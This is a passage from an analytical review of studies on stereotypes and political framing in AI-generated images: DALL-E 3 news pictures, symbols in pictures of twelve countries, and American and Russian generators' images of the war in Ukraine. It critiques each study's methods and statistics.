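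Missing codes have a limited effect on the overall result for tone, because only 116 of the 1,200 pictures have no tone code. Even if all 116 were positive or neutral, half of all the pictures would still be negative. Missing codes could affect the ethnicity results more, since more than 700 pictures have no ethnicity code.

The 35 neutral prompts came before any corrections, so their 140 images are the best evidence of DALL-E 3's defaults. A simple reanalysis would report these images separately, with one result per prompt. The sample would be small, but the results would be much clearer.

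About a third of the pictures fully matched their prompts, 52.7 percent partially matched and 14.6 percent did not match. This measure has a similar weakness, because partial matches include pictures with elements that nobody requested. A generator given only the word "shopper" has to add a person, clothes and a shop, so every picture of a shopper contains such elements.

### Which counter prompts worked

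According to Elhosary, specific prompts worked better than vague ones. The prompt "businessman" produced a young Western man in an office, and "African middle-aged businessman" corrected both his age and his origin. Adding "ensuring diversity and inclusion" also helped, turning the family in the food line into a racially mixed group. The same phrase worked less well for people fleeing a bombing in a rural area, where DALL-E 3 drew two Western-looking people and made everyone else African.

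Positive adjectives in the prompt changed the tone of the pictures, as long as they were moderate. "Resilient" produced pictures of determined refugees in a boat, while "happy" produced implausibly cheerful people. These are observations about examples, because Elhosary did not code the pictures before and after each change in a way that allows comparison. She acknowledges that the design did not allow a systematic test.

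Some details were very hard to remove. It took several attempts to get Arab protesters without a red-and-white keffiyeh. In pictures of hostages, the best result still had a gun, pointing downwards. A prompt for refugee women fleeing in a small boat produced women sitting still while men rowed.

The failed attempts to remove objects may have a technical cause. Image generators have often handled negation badly, and the prompt "no gun" still contains the word "gun". Elhosary avoided traditional clothing when she asked for Middle Eastern shoppers "in casual attire", which fits this explanation because she described what to draw instead of what to leave out. If this is the reason, the keffiyeh's persistence in the images is weaker evidence of a strong stereotype than she suggests.

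Adding an ethnicity to a prompt can also change the setting. "Shopper" produced Western men in shopping malls, while adding "African" moved the scene to a traditional street market. OpenAI documented that adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed the blurred background as well as the man. A user who corrects one stereotype in this way may introduce another without noticing.

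### The missing comparison with news photographs

Elhosary gave DALL-E 3 the prompt "refugee crisis" with either "Syrian" or "Ukrainian" added. The Syrian version showed a shaggy-haired man holding his child in a dusty place. The Ukrainian version showed a mother in a clean, orderly scene with few signs of suffering. Elhosary considers the treatment of Ukrainians more sympathetic.

This is the study's best example of mirrored prompts, but it uses only one prompt for each nationality. Some of the difference may reflect real events. After Russia's invasion, Ukraine barred most men between 18 and 60 from leaving, so a mother is a reasonable choice for a typical adult Ukrainian refugee. The ban would not explain why one scene is dusty and the other clean.

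Comparing DALL-E 3's pictures with news photographs could show whether the model added anything of its own, but Elhosary did not do this. Other studies suggest that the press also treats Syrian and Ukrainian refugees differently. *Preferred refugees* (2025) examines how Western news agencies' photographs distinguish the two groups and relates the difference to a colonial habit of presenting non-Western people as "others". Alioğlu (2025), in *Visual Narratives of Syrian and Ukrainian Refugees in European Media*, compares pictures of the two groups in major European online outlets. In the University of Glasgow's *How the media's double standard is failing refugees*, Bleiker describes mothers and children as among the world's most recognisable humanitarian symbols. DALL-E 3 may have learned its image of a Ukrainian mother from such pictures.

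To find out whether the generator copied or exaggerated the difference, the same coders would have to apply one codebook to both news photographs and generated pictures. If 60 percent of the photographs and 95 percent of the generated pictures showed Syrians as passive, for example, the generator would have exaggerated the pattern. For jobs and everyday activities, population figures can serve as the baseline. Cordero, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for 2,800 DALL-E 3 pictures, comparing the gender and race of the people shown with real-world statistics.

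It is also uncertain which picture would help refugees more. Elhosary cites a study by Kortendiek and Oertel, who found that showing refugees as victims made Germans see them as dependent and reduced support for taking them in. If that applies here, the dusty Syrian father could lose support because viewers pity him. Measuring the picture's political effect would require an experiment with viewers, since a coder can only record that he looks helpless.

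Repeating Elhosary's study with DALL-E 3 is no longer practical. OpenAI removed the model from its developer API on 12 May 2026, according to the company's *Deprecations* page, and Notebookcheck reported that it would also remove it from ChatGPT on 30 August. A new study would have to use a successor such as GPT Image 2 and compare its images with current news photographs.

### Is the generator a passive mediator?

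Elhosary calls her framework algorithmic-mediated visual framing. Journalists and editors used to create a picture's frame by choosing the event, the photograph and the composition. In her framework, a journalist who uses a generator is still an active agent, who chooses the event, writes the prompt and revises it until the picture is acceptable. The generator is a passive mediator that has no intentions of its own and turns the prompt into a picture using associations from its training data. Together they produce what she calls a co-constructed frame.

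How much the generator adds to an image depends on the prompt. "An immigrant" leaves almost everything to the generator, while "An immigrant crossing borders illegally" already contains an accusation, and the generator supplies the face, the clothes and the landscape. The framework is useful for an audit because it separates what the user requested from what the system added.

"Passive" is accurate if it only means that DALL-E 3 had no political aims. But Elhosary also argues that generators reproduce existing biases instead of introducing new ones. This is harder to defend because she also describes generators as amplifying those biases, and a system that turns a moderate difference into an extreme one has changed the message.

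Developers' choices also affect the pictures. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data and found that the filters removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. It then loosened its broad filters, partly to correct the resulting bias against drawing women. In early tests, people in DALL-E 3's pictures were mostly young, White and female, so OpenAI also tuned ChatGPT's rewriting to describe a more diverse range of people. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reported hidden instructions to specify gender and race in an unbiased way, especially for subjects such as professions.

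These adjustments don't seem to have worked well in Elhosary's study. Her global health prompts included "doctor" and "nurse", yet 72 of the 80 health pictures coded for skin tone showed light skin. ChatGPT may have failed to rewrite the prompts as intended, or OpenAI may have changed the instructions by August 2024. In either case, several layers of decisions in the system shaped the pictures, so researchers can't attribute a pattern to the training data alone without testing the other layers.

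Balestri's newer results also suggest that image generators don't simply reflect society. Across the four prompts, GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 71 percent of pictures, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women in 94 percent. The two systems can't both accurately reflect the gender balance of the same society. About 96 percent of the people in both systems' pictures were White, according to the software that classified them. Balestri treats the systems as black boxes, so it is unclear from the results whether the gender difference comes from training data, later tuning or prompt rewriting.

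*Using generative AI to investigate the multimodal representation of refugees and migrants* (2025) treats generated pictures as a way to find patterns in how these groups are shown online. This method is less reliable if developers have tuned the generator to show more women or fewer weapons, because the generated pictures may then reflect those decisions as much as they reflect the internet.

Elhosary says that algorithms reflect their developers' values, but the framework gives developers no separate role. The framework would be more accurate if it treated developers as another active agent, whose choices affect every user's pictures, and dropped the word "passive". Auditors could then compare versions of a system from before and after a developer's change, as well as different prompts.

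Elhosary's pictures came from prompts that she thought journalists might write, but whether journalists use such pictures needs checking. She lists Le Monde, L'Équipe and Le Parisien among the news organisations that have adopted image generators, but DW Innovation's *The visual AI revolution that isn't yet* describes a profession that still resists using generated pictures to tell stories. Charities may be a better place to look. The University of East Anglia reported on a study of 171 AI pictures used in charity campaigns, of which 51 were about poverty, often with children in them. *Communicating the Crisis or Misinforming the Public?* (Elhosary, Issaka and colleagues, 2026) avoids guessing at prompts by studying AI pictures of the 2025 California wildfires that people had already shared.

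## Pictures of twelve countries: political and traditional symbols

Elhosary's codebook for DALL-E 3's news pictures had a single entry for cultural symbols, such as traditional dress. In *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, Zhao and Liu (2025) focused on symbols, coding 396 generated pictures of 12 countries. They found flags and other signs of the state mostly in pictures of the United States and Britain. Pictures of other countries, including France and Germany, mainly showed traditional clothes, old buildings and festivals. Zhao and Liu interpret this as a new form of Orientalism, a term for the West's habit of depicting the East as exotic and backward.

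### The prompts and the coding

Every prompt had the form "[concept] in [country]", for example "women in China". The 11 concepts were the country itself, people, women, men, elderly people, children, students, cities, architecture, festivals and cuisine. In September and October 2025, Zhao and Liu ran each prompt once on each of three generators: OpenAI's GPT Image 1, Midjourney (they don't give the version) and Nano Banana. Nano Banana is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a proprietary model (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025, *Culture in Action*), though Zhao and Liu describe it as open source.

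The codebook has five variables.

| Variable | Scale | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Political symbols | number visible | national flags, coats of arms, the White House, the Kremlin, Big Ben, the Statue of Liberty, portraits of leaders, slogans |
| Cultural symbols | number visible | kimonos, saris, temples, churches, the Taj Mahal, the Eiffel Tower, red lanterns, Christmas trees, traditional food |
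| Flag prominence | 0 to 4 | from no flag to a flag as the central focus |
| Sovereignty | yes or no | any sign of state power, including a flag |
| Modernity | 1 to 5 | from fully traditional to fully modern |

Four vision-language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B) coded all the pictures. Krippendorff's alpha among the models was 0.84 for political symbols, 0.81 for cultural symbols and 0.88 for flags. Two human experts then coded 67 pictures. Their alpha was 0.97 for flag prominence, 0.94 for sovereignty, 0.85 for political symbols, 0.82 for cultural symbols and 0.76 for modernity. Agreement between the models' consensus and the experts was 0.82 overall, far better than GPT-4o's result for the symbols in extremist magazines.

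Zhao and Liu chose the 67 pictures from those the models disagreed on. These were probably harder than average, which makes the 0.82 more impressive. But the experts never saw the pictures that all four models coded the same way, so they couldn't catch mistakes that all four made.

### Flags for two countries

The last column is Zhao and Liu's Visual Orientalism Index, which subtracts a score for exoticism from a score for political sovereignty.

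| Country | Political symbols per picture | Cultural symbols per picture | Flag prominence | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.79 | 1.92 | 2.13 | +0.17 |
| United Kingdom | 1.17 | 3.17 | 1.84 | +0.02 |
| Australia | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.67 | −0.24 |
| Brazil | 0.33 | 3.08 | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| France | 0.31 | 3.73 | 0.32 | −0.44 |
| Russia | 0.51 | 3.89 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| South Korea | 0.20 | 3.43 | 0.16 | −0.48 |
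| Germany | 0.19 | 3.55 | 0.20 | −0.49 |
| China | 0.09 | 4.21 | 0.02 | −0.56 |
| India | 0.12 | 4.34 | 0.04 | −0.57 |
| Japan | 0.06 | 4.54 | 0.02 | −0.58 |
| Egypt | 0.09 | 4.67 | 0.00 | −0.64 |

Pictures of the United States and Britain averaged 1.48 political symbols each, while those of the other ten countries averaged 0.22. Cultural symbols outnumbered political ones for every country, even the United States. The British pictures had almost as many cultural symbols as the South Korean ones, but they also included flags.

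Zhao and Liu first compared pictures of five Western countries with pictures of seven others. The Western pictures had fewer cultural symbols (2.87 against 4.02) and more prominent flags, and both differences were statistically significant. The difference in political symbols was not significant (p = 0.065), because the pictures of France, Germany and Australia had so few. After noticing this, Zhao and Liu compared the United States and Britain with the other ten countries and got a t-value of 8.33.

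The usual threshold of 2.23 doesn't apply to a pair chosen after seeing the results. If the 12 averages were random numbers from one bell curve, comparing the top two with the rest would typically give a t of about 2.7. The t of 8.33 here is far higher, so the selection alone is very unlikely to explain the gap.

Crowded festival pictures don't explain the whole gap, although they can raise an average because the coders counted every visible flag. The 15 pictures of Western festivals averaged 3.13 political symbols, or about 47 of the 125 symbols in all 165 Western pictures. Even if all 47 came from American and British festivals, the other pictures of those two countries would average about 0.85, nearly four times the figure for the remaining countries. Flag prominence shows the same gap, and a single parade picture can't distort that measure much because its maximum is 4.

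It is less clear what the two countries have in common. Zhao and Liu call the pattern "English-language centrism", but the pictures of Australia had no more political symbols than those of Brazil. They suggest that Australia's remote position may outweigh its language. The sample has only three English-speaking countries, so one exception is a serious problem for the theory.

### What so few pictures can show

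Each country has 33 pictures, 11 from each generator. Suppose 10 percent of a generator's pictures of one country contain a flag. With 11 pictures per country, a researcher has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the share for the other country is at least about 63 percent. With 33 pictures per country, that threshold falls to about 38 percent. The contrast between the United States and Japan is large enough to detect. The order of the countries lower down the table means little, since France's average represents about ten political symbols and Germany's about six.

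Each prompt, such as "festivals in Egypt", produced only three pictures, one from each generator. Zhao and Liu made 36 pictures for each concept, but their tests of individual concepts use 144 observations, probably because they entered the four AI models' codes for each picture as if they came from four different pictures. The difference between Western and Eastern festivals is large enough to remain after correcting for this.

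Zhao and Liu conclude that the pictures exoticize non-Western women in particular, but this result is probably not statistically significant. Pictures of non-Western women had 3.90 cultural symbols on average, compared with 2.52 for non-Western men and about 2.4 for Western women and men. The reported test of the interaction between gender and region implies 264 observations, but there were only 72 pictures of women or men. At the same effect size, 72 observations would give an F-value of about 2.2, and significance requires about 4.

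The comparison of generators is also unreliable. Zhao and Liu report that GPT Image 1 was the least biased, and credit OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias. But on their measure of the balance between political and cultural symbols, it had the largest gap between West and East (0.98, against 0.79 for Midjourney and 0.65 for Nano Banana). The three gaps average 0.81. Since each generator drew every country equally often, the gap for all pictures together should also be 0.81, but Zhao and Liu report 0.18.

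### From symbols to Orientalism

In *Orientalism* (1978), the literary scholar Edward Said argued that Western writers and scholars had constructed an unchanging, exotic East as the opposite of the West, and that this helped justify Western rule. Zhao and Liu apply his argument to generated pictures. They reason that a flag or a parliament presents a nation as a state that can act, while traditional dress and temples present it as a culture with a past but no political authority. A generator that depicts some nations with flags and others with traditional dress therefore repeats the unequal relationship Said described. They attribute this pattern to training data mostly in English and to the dominance of American technology companies.

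The index builds in this interpretation. Flags raise the sovereignty score in three ways: through their prominence, as political symbols and as signs of sovereignty. The absence of a flag can also add as much as 0.3 to the exoticism score. A picture of a fully modern glass office tower in Berlin, with no national symbols, would have an index of −0.3, which Zhao and Liu would call cultural exoticisation. Australia's index is higher, at −0.24, so it is no evidence that the generators made Australia look exotic.

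The lists of symbols also create differences. Big Ben counts as political because it belongs to Parliament, while the Eiffel Tower counts as cultural, so a generator that draws each capital's best-known landmark will make Britain look more political than France. Similarly, ten women in saris on an Indian street add ten cultural symbols, while ten women in jeans on an American street add none, although both groups may be wearing everyday clothes. The flag gap is the study's most reliable result because these rules can't explain it.

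The claim that a flag grants a nation political dignity is harder to accept. Malakouti and colleagues treat conspicuous flags as a stereotype. They used six image generators, including GPT Image 1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to depict social activities in 16 countries, and compared the results with real photographs from the web. National flags were among the most exaggerated elements for nine countries: Brazil, Italy, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United States. Zhao and Liu's sample includes only two of these nine. If it had also included Mexico, Turkey and South Africa, flags might not have looked like a privilege of Anglo-American countries.

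This evidence is limited because software scored the exaggeration, and its scores correlated only modestly with people's judgements (0.29, compared with 0.34 between two people). The scores also measure how exaggerated the images were relative to real photographs, not how many flags they contained.

Said's theory is also flexible enough to fit almost any result. If all Western countries had received flags, this would have confirmed the old division between West and East. When France and Germany did not, Zhao and Liu concluded that the boundary of Orientalism had moved, because Said described that boundary as changing with power. A stricter test would require stating in advance which countries should look exotic and why.

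The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that generators treat some countries as normal and others as special cases. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), which audited open models across six countries, found that prompts naming no country produced mostly modern scenes typical of the Global North. Malakouti and colleagues found that all six generators they tested drew activities somewhat less faithfully for countries in the Global South. But if American life is the default, American pictures should need fewer national symbols, not more. Zhao and Liu's prompts always named the country, which may have pushed the generators to show it somehow.

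### Captions, tourists and the language of the prompt

Captions might explain the flags, even if the generator has learned no hierarchy of nations. A photographer in Ohio has little reason to write "United States" under a picture of a kitchen, but may well do so under a picture of a flag. A generator trained on such captions would associate the country's name with flags even if most photographs taken there contain none. Researchers could check this in an open training dataset by coding photographs from each country in two sets, those with the country's name in the caption and those without it. If flags are common only in the first set, captions are the likelier cause.

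The temples in the generated pictures may come from tourists' photographs. Visitors to Kyoto photograph shrines more often than supermarkets and are likely to caption them "Japan". Comparing the generated pictures with photographs posted by residents and by visitors would help test this. If they resemble the visitors' photographs much more closely, the generator has learned a traveller's view. That wouldn't refute the Orientalist reading, since Western travellers' taste for the exotic is part of what Said criticised. However, it would explain the exotic pictures of France and Germany without reference to power, because tourists photograph castles there too.

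The language of the prompt can change a picture even when the prompt names no country. According to *SoS* (2026), a study of multilingual prompts, Stable Diffusion drew trees in more than 68 percent of pictures from Finnish prompts, often in snowy forests. When the generator FLUX was given Chinese prompts, its pictures contained 61.9 percent of the visual stereotypes of Chinese people in a reference list. Prompting in the local language may therefore add clichés instead of removing them. To separate the effect of the language from that of the country's name, a researcher would ask for each country in several languages, including "women in China" in French and "women in France" in Chinese. If the symbols change with the language, the country's name matters less than Zhao and Liu assume.

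Prompt rewriting is another possible source of the symbols. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 for 280 everyday subjects such as "a living room". They measured how much the meaning of the rewritten text changed when the request named a country, with 0 meaning no change. Naming the United States changed the meaning least (0.21 to 0.31, depending on the system), followed by Britain (0.24 to 0.35). Naming Finland in a Finnish prompt changed it most, by up to 0.47. The systems added pyramids and hieroglyphs for Egypt, sombreros for Mexico, and snow for Finland, even when the subject was politics or advertising.

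Urman and colleagues then gave both the original prompts and GPT Image 1.5's rewritten versions to two image models that do no rewriting. Only the rewritten prompts made kangaroos distinctive of Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones distinctive of British ones. For India, bindis and dhotis were already distinctive with the original prompts, so the image models added stereotypes of their own. The main experiment used English prompts for four countries and tested one system's rewriting. In a smaller test on Switzerland, which also used translated prompts, rewriting had an effect beyond that of language. Zhao and Liu report no rewritten prompts, so it is unclear how many of the flags and temples in their pictures came from rewriting.

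The rewriting results don't fit either version of Orientalism very well. Switzerland and the Nordic countries had the narrowest and most repetitive vocabularies, which Said's theory would not predict. Nor would English-language centrism predict that Germany and Romania would be among the least affected.

Zhao and Liu also can't test their claim about American companies, because American companies made all three generators. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) offers a small contrast in its examples from the Indian generator Kalaido.ai, which showed Indian men and women in various activities without exotic dress. Running the 132 prompts on generators from several countries would show whether the developer's location matters.

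### The same symbol in different places

Flags, capitols and traditional clothes are easy to recognise, but their political meaning depends on the place and the viewer. A picture of the US Capitol may stand for democratic government or, since the January 2021 attack, for a threat to it. In Qi and Ling's study of Congress, Republicans' pictures contained flags more often than Democrats', so a national symbol can also suggest a party.

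One object can belong to both of Zhao and Liu's categories. The GDELT Project's *Generative Image AI* describes how one generator, when asked for an inspiring picture of Türkiye, repeatedly produced women wearing the Turkish flag as a hijab. A coder would have to count the flag as a political symbol and the hijab as a cultural one. The headscarf is also political in Türkiye, where the state barred it from universities and public offices for decades, but a foreign coder might record it as folklore.

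Separate codes for a flag on a ministry, a flag on a T-shirt and a flag in a protester's hands would solve part of the problem. People who live in a country should judge whether a picture flatters or demeans it, and they don't all view stereotypes the same way. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Swiss participants recognised stereotypes in pictures of Switzerland but didn't regard them as harmful, because the country promotes that idealised image to attract tourists. Ugandan participants thought stereotypes could damage their tourist industry.

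## Russia's war against Ukraine in American and Russian generators

The three generators Zhao and Liu studied all came from American companies. Makhortykh and Bareikytė (2025), in *Generic visuality of war?*, compared an American generator, Midjourney, with a Russian one, Kandinsky, using Ukrainian cities at war as the subject. Kandinsky comes from Sber, a bank controlled by the Russian state. Its origin showed clearly in the requests it refused, but much less in the pictures it made.

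### Real and invented events in 41 cities

All the prompts followed one pattern, for example "Generate a professional photo of the city of Avdiivka under attack by Russia." Makhortykh and Bareikytė varied the city, the condition (under attack, occupied or liberated) and the actor (Russia or NATO), which gave 246 combinations for each generator. The 41 cities ranged from those Russia had destroyed and occupied, such as Mariupol, to those the war had hardly touched, such as Lviv.

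All the NATO prompts describe invented events, since NATO has not attacked, occupied or liberated any Ukrainian city. Some of the Russian prompts do too, such as those about the occupation of Lviv. Makhortykh and Bareikytė included NATO because Kremlin disinformation presents it as a party to the war, and that disinformation could have entered the training data. They had also planned to name Ukraine as an actor, but Kandinsky refused every prompt that contained the word.

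The pictures date from the first two weeks of March 2024, so the results describe old versions of both systems. The article doesn't report how many pictures were analyzed. The codebook covered nine content elements (including ruins, combat, living people, dead people, military machines and religious symbols), the viewpoint and the light. The article also doesn't report intercoder reliability. This omission matters little for tanks but more for light, where coders had to distinguish "natural-gloomy" from "natural-gloomy-sunny", meaning a cloudy scene with a little sun.

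### What Kandinsky refused to draw

Midjourney produced images for every prompt, while Kandinsky refused 49 percent. The study's strongest evidence of political skew is that Kandinsky refused every prompt about a Russian attack but produced images for some about NATO attacks. The prompts otherwise used the same cities and wording, so the difference must come from the actor's name. For example, a user could get an image of NATO attacking Kyiv, which never happened, but not of Russia's actual attack on the city.

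The other refusals are harder to explain. Kandinsky rejected some prompts about cities "liberated by Russia", although that is the Kremlin's description, and drew cities "occupied by Russia", although Russian law may prohibit calling them that. This pattern fits a crude filter that reacts to certain combinations of words better than one built to enforce the official line. A researcher could test this by putting the same words into harmless prompts, such as one for a Russian footballer on the attack. Sber has also published the weights of several versions of Kandinsky, so a researcher could run one without the filters of the Telegram bot that Makhortykh and Bareikytė used and see what the model itself draws for the refused prompts.

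American generators can also have high refusal rates. Adobe's Firefly declined more than half of the prompts about the war in a study by Laba, Roman and Parmelee (2025), *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war*. An auditor therefore has to look at which requests a system refuses as well as how many. The Russian chatbot Alice offers a parallel to Kandinsky in text. It censored itself in a test, reported by Euronews (2026), in which the organisation Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian disinformation narratives, including whether the Bucha massacre was staged.

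### Churches, ruins and sunlight

In the pictures they did make, both generators mostly showed ruined buildings from above, with few people. Ruins made up more than 70 percent of the content elements in Kandinsky's pictures, followed by religious symbols, usually Orthodox churches. In Midjourney's pictures, ruins were followed by combat and then living people, and there were more tanks, helicopters and guns than in Kandinsky's.

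These shares are proportions of the elements, not of the pictures. A ruin makes up 100 percent of the elements in a picture that shows nothing else, but 25 percent in a picture that also shows a tank, a soldier and a gun. Kandinsky's higher share therefore doesn't prove that it drew ruins more often.

Midjourney produced images for all the prompts, so its output allows a full comparison of the two actors. The table lists the tendencies Makhortykh and Bareikytė describe.

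| City | Russia as actor | NATO as actor |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack | combat; gloomy; mostly from above | combat, more military machines; gloomy; mostly from above |
| Occupied | churches, few ruins; sunny; mostly from above | more military machines; less gloomy; often from street level |
| Liberated | churches, few ruins; sunny; often from street level | more military machines; gloomy; often from street level |

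Midjourney's images of liberation by Russia showed sunlight and churches, while its images of liberation by NATO showed gloom and military vehicles. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect from an American generator with a national bias. When asked for Mariupol or Popasna under Russian occupation, Midjourney produced beautiful, intact cities, although Russian forces had largely destroyed both.

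Captions in the training data may be the cause, as with the flags in Zhao and Liu's pictures, if "Russia" often appears under photographs of churches and "NATO" under photographs of military equipment. If so, the same churches should appear when the prompt asks for an ordinary Russian city without mentioning war. The result is not neutral even if the cause is innocent, because a picture of an undamaged Mariupol hides what the occupying army did there. Such a picture would suit Russian propaganda whether an American or a Russian system generated it.

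Kandinsky's pictures were greyer and almost always showed the city from above. A few details could suggest sympathy for Russia. Street-level views appeared for some of the Russian prompts but never when NATO attacked or occupied a city. Sunny pictures were most common when the prompt had Russia occupying cities that, in reality, it had never taken and the war had barely damaged. But that group has only five cities, so a few pictures could have produced the pattern.

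Makhortykh and Bareikytė also argue that Kandinsky's dark pictures repeat a stereotype of Eastern Europe as backward. This is not very convincing, because they criticise Midjourney's sunny pictures for showing cities at war as thriving. A destroyed city under a grey sky may be the more accurate picture.

The study uses only one generator from each country, so it can't separate the influence of the country from that of the company, the training data or the house style. Makhortykh and Bareikytė say that Midjourney was trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of pictures from the web, and Kandinsky on OpenAI's "CLIP dataset". But CLIP is a model that matches pictures with captions, so this doesn't tell us which pictures Kandinsky was trained on. Comparing several generators from each country would be a better test. For text, Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) has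 already compared chatbots from several countries, including a Ukrainian one.

### Soldiers without casualties

On 29 August 2024, Laba and colleagues entered 23 prompts into Midjourney 6.1, Firefly and Stable Diffusion and collected 200 pictures. Seven prompts were neutral, seven took a Ukrainian viewpoint and seven took a Russian one. One neutral prompt was "Illustrate the current state of the Russia-Ukraine war". The last two prompts asked for hypothetical products, such as a film poster.

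People appeared in 156 of the pictures, and 103 of those showed soldiers, who were mostly male and conventionally attractive. Static scenes outnumbered scenes of action by 145 to 55. The tone was sombre in 87 pictures, tense in 28, and peaceful in either 6 or 12 (the published percentages and counts disagree). The typical picture showed a stoic soldier or civilian looking out over ruins. Few pictures showed death, injury, refugees or suffering children.

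Two people tested the codebook on 35 pictures. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was at least 0.81 on whether people were present, how many there were and how far away they seemed. It was between 0.41 and 0.60 on emotional tone, gender, perspective and cultural references, which included flags. Krippendorff would consider that too weak even for tentative conclusions. None of the 11 attributes in the final codebook records death or injury, so the study's main finding, that the pictures sanitise the war, is based on the researchers' impression instead of a count.

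Laba and colleagues argue that long shots (75 pictures) and oblique angles (51) make viewers feel detached from the people shown. This builds on Laba's 2024 study of Midjourney, which treated frame size as a way of placing the viewer closer to the subject or further away. According to Makhortykh and Bareikytė, that study found that a few motifs, mainly fighters and destruction, dominated Midjourney's pictures of the war. The motifs seem fairly stable, but the number of people depends on the prompt. Makhortykh and Bareikytė asked for photographs of cities and got few people, while Laba and colleagues asked mostly for scenes and symbols of the war and got people in 78 percent of pictures. The city pictures alone are therefore not enough evidence that generators remove people from war.

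Neither study tested the images on viewers. Laba and colleagues suggest that war pictures that leave out violence could desensitise people and make them less willing to help victims. However, research on desensitisation mostly concerns repeated exposure to violence, so it does not directly support this prediction.

### Missing compared with what?

Entman counted what a message leaves out as part of its frame, but no coder can list everything absent from a picture, so omissions can be measured only by comparing the picture with something else. A picture of Mariupol intact can be compared with the known facts, which it contradicts. For pictures that don't show a particular event, news photographs are a more suitable baseline.

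Laba and colleagues contrast the generated pictures with press coverage of earlier conflicts, which was often graphic. For example, 23 to 30 percent of British newspapers' photographs of the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon were graphic, counting pictures of mourning and coffins. But Laba and colleagues also cite research on photographs of the war in Ukraine, which differ little from the generated pictures in this respect. The newspaper figures below come from a study by Young and Omosun.

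| Source of pictures | Rubble or destruction | Injured Ukrainian civilians |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | 42% | none |
| The New York Times | 33% | under 3% |
| Ukrainian outlet | 14% | under 3% |
| Russian outlet | 2% | none |
| Three generators | 35.5% | not counted |

Even if none of the 200 generated pictures showed a casualty, that would be weak evidence that the generators sanitise this war more than the press does. Another study found dead or wounded people in only 1 to 2 percent of pictures on Russian and Ukrainian news sites. If the true rate for generated pictures were also 2 percent, and the 200 pictures were independent, the chance of seeing no casualties would be about 2 percent. But the picture counts suggest that each system made four pictures per prompt, or about 50 sets. If the pictures in a set were nearly identical, as Elhosary found with DALL-E 3, the chance would be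 about 36 percent.

Rubble is more informative because the outlets differ so much on it. The three generators were close to the two Western newspapers and far from the Russian outlet, as would be expected if their training data contained many Western news photographs. Kandinsky showed many ruins, unlike the Russian outlet, so its pictures did not simply follow the Russian press. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different codebooks and Makhortykh and Bareikytė's prompts mentioned attacks and occupations.

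The generators' content rules could also reduce the number of casualties shown in the images. Midjourney told users to avoid shocking or disturbing pictures, and Adobe prohibited gore. Laba and colleagues cite terms for Stable Diffusion that contain no such restriction, yet they don't report more graphic pictures from it, which suggests that rules aren't the whole explanation. However, they identify the Stable Diffusion system only by its sampling method, DPM++ 2M Karras, and not by its model version, so it is difficult to know what its developers had filtered from the training data.

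### Text and pictures on the same war

Roman, Laba and Parmelee also studied text in *“The architect of the invasion” vs. “a symbol of resilience”* (2026), which analysed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude described the war in November 2024. The chatbots generally used the same emphasis, tone and moral judgements as most American and European news organisations, presenting Russia as the aggressor and Ukraine as the victim. The chatbots were less good at putting Russian government propaganda into context.

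This is a recognisable political position, but it isn't necessarily a distortion. The UN General Assembly also called the invasion aggression in March 2022, by 141 votes to 5. Chatbots also cited sources linked to the Russian state in almost a fifth of their answers about the war, according to *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), which tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Citing such a source can give it credibility even when the chatbot doesn't endorse it.

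A national position is much harder to find in the pictures. Two results seem to favour Ukraine, though neither is strong evidence. The first is that 28 pictures contained a Ukrainian flag and only four a Russian one. Firefly made 18 of the 28, and it answered more of the Ukrainian-viewpoint prompts than of the Russian-viewpoint ones. More than 60 percent of the pictures for the two hypothetical prompts also had Ukrainian flags. If each system made four pictures for each of these prompts, the two prompts account for at least 15 of the 28 pictures with Ukrainian flags, leaving at most 13 among the other 176 pictures.

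Volodymyr Zelensky usually appeared in close-up and Vladimir Putin in a medium shot, which Laba and colleagues interpret as a warmer treatment of Zelensky. But Midjourney refused every prompt about Putin, and Firefly's listed refusals also cover all of them. The pictures of Putin must therefore have come from Stable Diffusion, while those of Zelensky came from several systems, so the difference in shot distance could be due to differences between the generators.

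Text and pictures also responded differently to the viewpoint in the prompt. The chatbots' answers resembled Western news even more when a prompt specified a Russian or Ukrainian identity. The image generators tended to show less destruction for a Russian viewpoint and more for a Ukrainian one, but there were exceptions, such as Midjourney's scenes of destruction for a prompt about the resilience of the Russian people. Ukrainian flags appeared in four pictures meant to take a Russian viewpoint.

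The text assigned blame, while the pictures mostly showed a sombre war with no visible culprit. Part of this difference comes from the medium, since a chatbot can hardly explain a war without saying who started it, but a picture cannot state a cause. The lack of blame in the pictures therefore doesn't show that their developers wanted to be neutral.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that no system appears in both studies. The text came from products of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, and the pictures from Midjourney, Adobe and Stable Diffusion. The studies also used different prompts and ran in different months. A direct test would put the same questions to one company's chatbot and image generator, as a study of ChatGPT's essays and pictures on American political themes did. On this war, the closest match is between the two Russian systems, Alice and Kandinsky. They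 come from different companies, but both avoided sensitive questions, so what Russian text and image systems have in common may be what they refuse to produce.

### Civilians without combatants in Gaza

Theodosiou and colleagues studied generated images of the 2023 war between Israel and Hamas and found almost the opposite of the soldier-heavy pictures. DALL-E 3 and DeepAI showed civilians, mothers and children among ruins, without soldiers, fighters or politicians. The researchers argue that this presents the war as a humanitarian disaster for which no one is responsible. That is a reasonable description of the pictures, but the prompts probably explain most of what they show.

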